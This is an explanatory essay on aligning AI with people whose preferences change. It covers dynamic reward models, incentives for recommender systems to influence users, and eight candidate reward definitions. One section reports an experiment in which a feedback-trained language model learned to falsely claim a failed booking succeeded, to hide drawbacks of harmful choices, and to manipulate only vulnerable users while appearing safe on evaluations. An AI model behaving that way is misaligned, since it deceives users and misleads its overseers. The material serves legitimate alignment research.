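People's preferences are less stable than this. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics. People who plan to wait for a larger reward often switch to a smaller one once they can have it immediately. After a difficult choice, people tend to value the option they picked more than they did before. Technology can also change preferences. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, giving up Facebook made people less politically polarised and improved their reported well-being.

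An agent that can change what a person wants can also change the standard it is judged by. For example, it could persuade its owner to enjoy a dirty room. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible answers to the question of which reward should count.

### The model

A dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP) is a tuple

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

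- S is the set of world states, and A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- Θ is the set of reward parameters. Each θ stands for a cognitive state of the person.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person would give a step if they were in cognitive state θ.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ in Θ is reachable, meaning that some policy could lead the person to it. An episode lasts H steps, and rewards are not discounted.

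A person in one cognitive state can also evaluate steps that happen while they are in another. For example, someone may object now to something they would later enjoy, and the model must be able to represent that objection.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them puts him in the "influenced" state, and leaving him alone returns him to his "natural" one. His rewards per step are as follows.

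| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over the whole episode. The optimal policy for natural Bob is never to show him conspiracies, even if he becomes a believer, while for influenced Bob it is always to show them. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if, as here, no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. An ordinary MDP has only one θ, so it is never ambiguous.

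Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and the agent shows conspiracies in k of them. Its regret is 110k under natural Bob's reward and 200(10 − k) under influenced Bob's. Even if the agent randomises, one of the two regrets must be at least about 710, so no agent can be close to value-aligned with both versions of Bob.

### Letting each moment judge itself

One obvious answer is to evaluate each step by the cognitive state the person is in at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. If the agent always shows conspiracies, the first step costs 100, because natural Bob hates it, and each later step earns 100 from influenced Bob. Over H steps the total is

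−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

Leaving Bob alone earns 10H over H steps, which is 20 over two steps, 30 over three, and 100 over ten. Turning him into a conspiracy theorist earns 0, 100, and 800 over the same horizons. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is therefore to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he strongly opposes this when the agent starts.

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective. They are usually rewarded for engagement, such as clicks, and a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The child who chose which parent to ask influenced only what it learned about the reward function, but a recommender system also changes the user's reward function.

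Real-time reward can even favour influence that the person opposes in every cognitive state. In another example, the original person assigns a reward of 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the influenced person assigns 25 and 20. Both would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50, but influencing them for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. This result depends on comparing numbers from two cognitive states. Subtracting 20 from both of the influenced person's rewards would leave their preferences the same and remove the incentive. Ana and Ben's shared room raised a similar problem, because their rewards had no common scale either.

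### Why adding θ to the state doesn't help

When the owner wanted plates of different colours at lunch and dinner, adding the colour of the lunch plates to the state solved the problem. A designer might likewise add θ to the state and use a single reward function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′). But someone still has to choose the reward for a step that natural Bob would give −100 and influenced Bob 100. Using the current θ gives the real-time reward again, and any other choice is a different definition of alignment. Recording the missing fact was enough for the plates because their owner had one clear preference, but no further fact about Bob's cognitive state would show which of his two conflicting preferences to use.

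The rewards and transitions may not be enough to determine the right choice. In a second story, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has more energy. The rewards and transitions are identical to Bob's. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the rewards and transitions must give the same answer in both cases.

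Carroll and colleagues accept that this argument relies partly on what the model leaves out. A fuller model could distinguish the two cases, for instance by including the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. But they doubt that designers could include every morally relevant fact about a system as open-ended as a social media feed.

### Serving the person who asked

A designer could instead evaluate the whole episode by the person's initial reward. The agent then gains nothing from changing the standard it is judged by, and it leaves natural Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent meets him, its best policy is to keep him one. If he recovered by chance, it would turn him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Learning his reward again later might not help, because by then he would ask the agent to keep doing the same thing.

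They also describe lock-in in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where doing a task makes the human player like it more. If the player initially cares only about delivering finished dishes, a robot serving them has a reason to stop them from ever picking up an onion, because they might come to enjoy preparing ingredients.

However, optimizing for the initial reward can still change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it, and his reward is −10 per step.

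Suppose the ambitious Derek assigns a reward of 10 to each year as a poet and 0 to each year of his present life. Ten years of poetry are worth 100 by this initial reward function, so an agent that maximises it will get him writing and keep him at it. By the reward function he has while writing, the same years are worth −100. The agent has no incentive to make him unhappy, but the life he asked for does. The agent would follow the same policy even if the poet were more miserable, so the initial reward function puts no limit on how bad the result can be for the person he becomes.

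### Influence and how far the agent looks ahead

An agent's influence on someone has to be measured against what would have happened otherwise. For this baseline, Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the agent does nothing at every step. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over sequences of θ under this policy. A policy influences the reward if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy optimal under it influences the reward.

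This definition includes side effects, so the change in Derek's preferences counts even though the agent gains nothing from it. The baseline can be hard to specify. For a social media feed, "doing nothing" might mean showing posts chronologically, showing random posts, or having no platform.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a condition under which real-time reward creates such an incentive. It applies to a finite, deterministic DR-MDP with two cognitive states, where the person can move from the original state to the new one but never back. Suppose some policy achieves a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy can achieve without it. Then every optimal policy influences the person if the horizon is long enough.

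In the proof, bringing about the change takes a limited number of steps, so it can lose only a limited amount of reward, while the gain that follows keeps growing. If the change loses 200 and the agent then gets 1 more per step, influence yields more total reward after more than 200 later steps. In a version of Bob's case where he can't change back, influencing him loses 110 in the first step compared with leaving him alone, then gains 90 in each later step.

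This seems to be a reason to make agents short-sighted. A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it can make a first step that lowers reward not worth taking. But it can also keep the agent from accounting for the later harm caused by influence that raises reward immediately.

Suppose, for example, that a trusting user gets a reward of 3 from clickbait and 2 from real news. One piece of clickbait leaves them permanently disillusioned, and from then on they get 1 from news and 0 from clickbait. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait earns at most 3 + 9 × 1 = 12, while ten pieces of news earn 20. A longer horizon therefore removes most of the incentive to show clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Some of the incentive remains,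 however. The best ten-step plan is nine pieces of news followed by one of clickbait, which earns 21 because the user's disillusionment lowers their rewards only after the episode ends.

A designer can't assume that either shortening or lengthening the horizon is safe. In one constructed example, influence is optimal only in episodes of 6 to 15 steps. A longer horizon might stop a recommender from using clickbait but create an incentive to make users addicted.

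It can even be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, and its operators keep retraining the predictor on the results. The recommender plans only one choice at a time, but each prediction depends on what it will show next. If the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges to the optimal policy for the whole session.

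### Language models that learn to manipulate users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model learns from its users' ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users in conversations of only one or two turns.

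In one task, the model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see that it did. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In another task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. This behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. A short horizon did not prevent it, just as the clickbait example would suggest.

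The model could also learn to manipulate only some users. When 2% of the users in a therapy-like task rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves and to behave properly with everyone else. Average behaviour can hide this kind of manipulation, and a test on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including none of the vulnerable ones.

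Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety data into training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety evaluations. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The experimenters designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results don't show how many real users would do the same. The results also only partly support the DR-MDP argument, because the model mostly succeeded by encouraging wishes that users already had or by hiding facts from them. It came closest to changing someone's reward in the advice task, where users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and then gave better ratings. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic.

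### The eight definitions

Carroll and colleagues compare the real-time and initial rewards with six alternatives.

| Definition | What the agent maximises | Reason to adopt it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step's reward under the θ of that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards the agent for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | The whole episode's reward under the last θ | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection, so influence can pay even in one step |
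| Initial | The whole episode's reward under the first θ | The agent can't gain by changing the standard | Can lock the person in, or change them and leave them miserable |
| Natural-shift | Each step's reward, averaged over the θ the person might have had by then without the agent | Allows for ordinary growth | Gives no credit for helping someone outgrow their natural course, and can still favour influence |
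| Constrained real-time | Real-time reward, using only policies that keep the natural reward evolution | Rules out influence altogether | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | The present step's reward under the current θ | An agent that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged | The whole episode's reward under one chosen θ | One version of the person may be the right judge | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
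| Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable (ParetoUD) | No single sum: the policy must be at least as good as inaction under every θ, with no further gain possible under one θ without a loss under another | No version of the person is worse off than without the agent | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

The next table shows the optimal behaviour under each definition, using the rewards above for clickbait and counting news as inaction. Where several policies tie, it shows the one that seems worst, as Carroll and colleagues do.

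| Definition | Bob, initially natural | Derek, initially ambitious | User, initially trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show conspiracies | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Show conspiracies | Encourage poetry until the last step, then stop | News |
| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leave alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait |
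| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait, then news |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen θ | Depends on the chosen θ | Depends on the chosen θ |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

An agent optimizing the final reward keeps Derek writing for years and stops just before the end, so that he becomes ambitious again and looks back with approval on a life he hated. The natural-shift reward leads to endless clickbait because the user would have stayed trusting without it, and a trusting user always gives clickbait a higher reward than news.

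Only the constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid bad influence in all three cases, and both do so by recommending inaction. That isn't much of a success, since the agent could do little good in these cases.

Carroll and colleagues also match these definitions to existing training methods, but warn that this requires strong simplifying assumptions. IRL resembles the initial reward definition if giving demonstrations doesn't change the person. The usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles the final reward definition if each word counts as a step, because annotators judge a response after reading all of it, and by then it may have persuaded them. It resembles the myopic reward definition if each reply counts as a step.

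### When only inaction passes

ParetoUD is the one definition that allows influence without anyone having to decide which cognitive state is right. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected sum of rewards over the episode under R_θ, and π_noop is the inaction policy. Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose a Pareto-efficient one. The comparisons are all within a single θ, so it doesn't matter if two cognitive states use different scales.

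In Bob's case, each step of conspiracies gives natural Bob −100 instead of 10, so any policy that might show them is worse for him than inaction. Only inaction passes, even though influenced Bob would gain 200 per step from the conspiracies. In general, if inaction is the only optimal policy for even one reachable θ, no other policy can pass.

ParetoUD doesn't always require inaction. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all rank staying undecided last. ParetoUD therefore lets the agent encourage either career, but it doesn't determine which one, even though the choice affects who Taylor becomes.

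Another problem is that any reachable θ can rule out a course of action, even a θ that only a bad agent would bring about. Suppose a tutor could teach a student mathematics, which the student wants now and would value later. If the tutor could also make the student hate every lesson, that possible reward function would rule out the lessons, even if the tutor would never do this.

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. This is too strong. Inaction always passes the comparison with itself, but it isn't Pareto-efficient in Taylor's case. Their claim that the definition would often recommend inaction in practice is more plausible.

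### Constraints on how people change

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limits on how they do so. In their model, θ has several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values. The agent maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to constraints on the course of events. One constraint, inner coherence, limits the total conflict between the layers over time. If a system keeps someone scrolling when they value time with their family, the conflict adds up and may exceed the limit. Another constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how much the person would object in hindsight to what happened.

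Neither of these constraints protects Bob. If the conspiracies change his wants and his values together, he has no inner conflict, and as a committed believer he approves of what happened. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final reward, because the agent has already influenced the person who looks back. Kanwal and Tran also want influence to be free of manipulation and people's beliefs to be well grounded. Protecting Bob would depend mostly on those conditions, which require a judgment about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

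That judgment is hard even when no AI system is trying to change anyone. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral judgments shifted between sessions of a study, and that some participants considered fewer features of each case over time. Their answers alone don't show whether they had worked out what mattered to them, in which case an agent should follow the later answers, or had stopped thinking carefully, in which case the earlier answers are better evidence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies how closely AI systems should follow the values of whole populations, which also change with social networks and the environment.

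### Could the right reward still be fixed?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of optimal behaviour towards a person who changes. Designers have to choose between building cautious systems that may do little and making judgments about acceptable influence that may be wrong. The paper's examples are simple, but one failure is enough to show that a definition doesn't work in general. Carroll and colleagues also assume that every θ and its dynamics are known, so better reward learning alone wouldn't remove the difficulty. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

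A defender of fixed rewards could say that the true reward applies to whole life histories, including changes of mind. Formally, any rule that scores a complete course of events can be written this way, by adding the full history to the state and setting the reward to 0 at every step except the last, where it equals the score. The result is an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward and the same optimal policies. But the real-time, final and initial rewards can all be written this way, so the construction doesn't help choose between them. Asking the person to rank whole lives doesn't settle the choice either. As Parfit argued, people always evaluate their lives from some particular time, and the two versions of Bob would rank the same lives differently.

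Another reply is that the true reward is what the person would want under ideal conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", for example, is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This is a privileged reward, and it gives a plausible answer for Bob, who would probably reject the conspiracies if he knew more. It is less helpful for Derek, who already knows that poetry may not make him happy. It is also hard to apply, because we can't put anyone into the ideal state and ask them, and inferring their ideal preferences from ordinary behaviour requires assumptions about human error that behaviour can't confirm, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

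The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests a compromise that uses a weighted average of the rewards of the person's different selves. Leaving Bob alone is then best if natural Bob's weight is above 200/310, or about 0.65. The answer depends on the weight and the scale of each self's rewards. Natural Bob could try to protect himself by reporting −1,000 for the conspiracies instead of −100, but influenced Bob could exaggerate just as easily.

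A defender might also deny that preferences change as much as they seem to. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that it is better to explain behaviour by changes in people's circumstances than in their tastes. For example, someone who refuses breakfast because they have already eaten hasn't changed their tastes. Carroll and colleagues agree that such cases shouldn't count as changes of reward, but point out that current learning methods don't reliably separate preferences from hunger, mistaken beliefs or temptation. An agent trained on the rewards these methods infer could therefore still gain by deceiving someone, even if that person's deeper preferences never changed.

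The fixed definition still works if the person's possible rewards all share an optimal policy. A vacuum cleaner that can't affect what its owner thinks about dirt or noise can safely treat the owner's reward as fixed while it cleans a room. That assumption isn't safe for a companion that talks to its owner every day for years.
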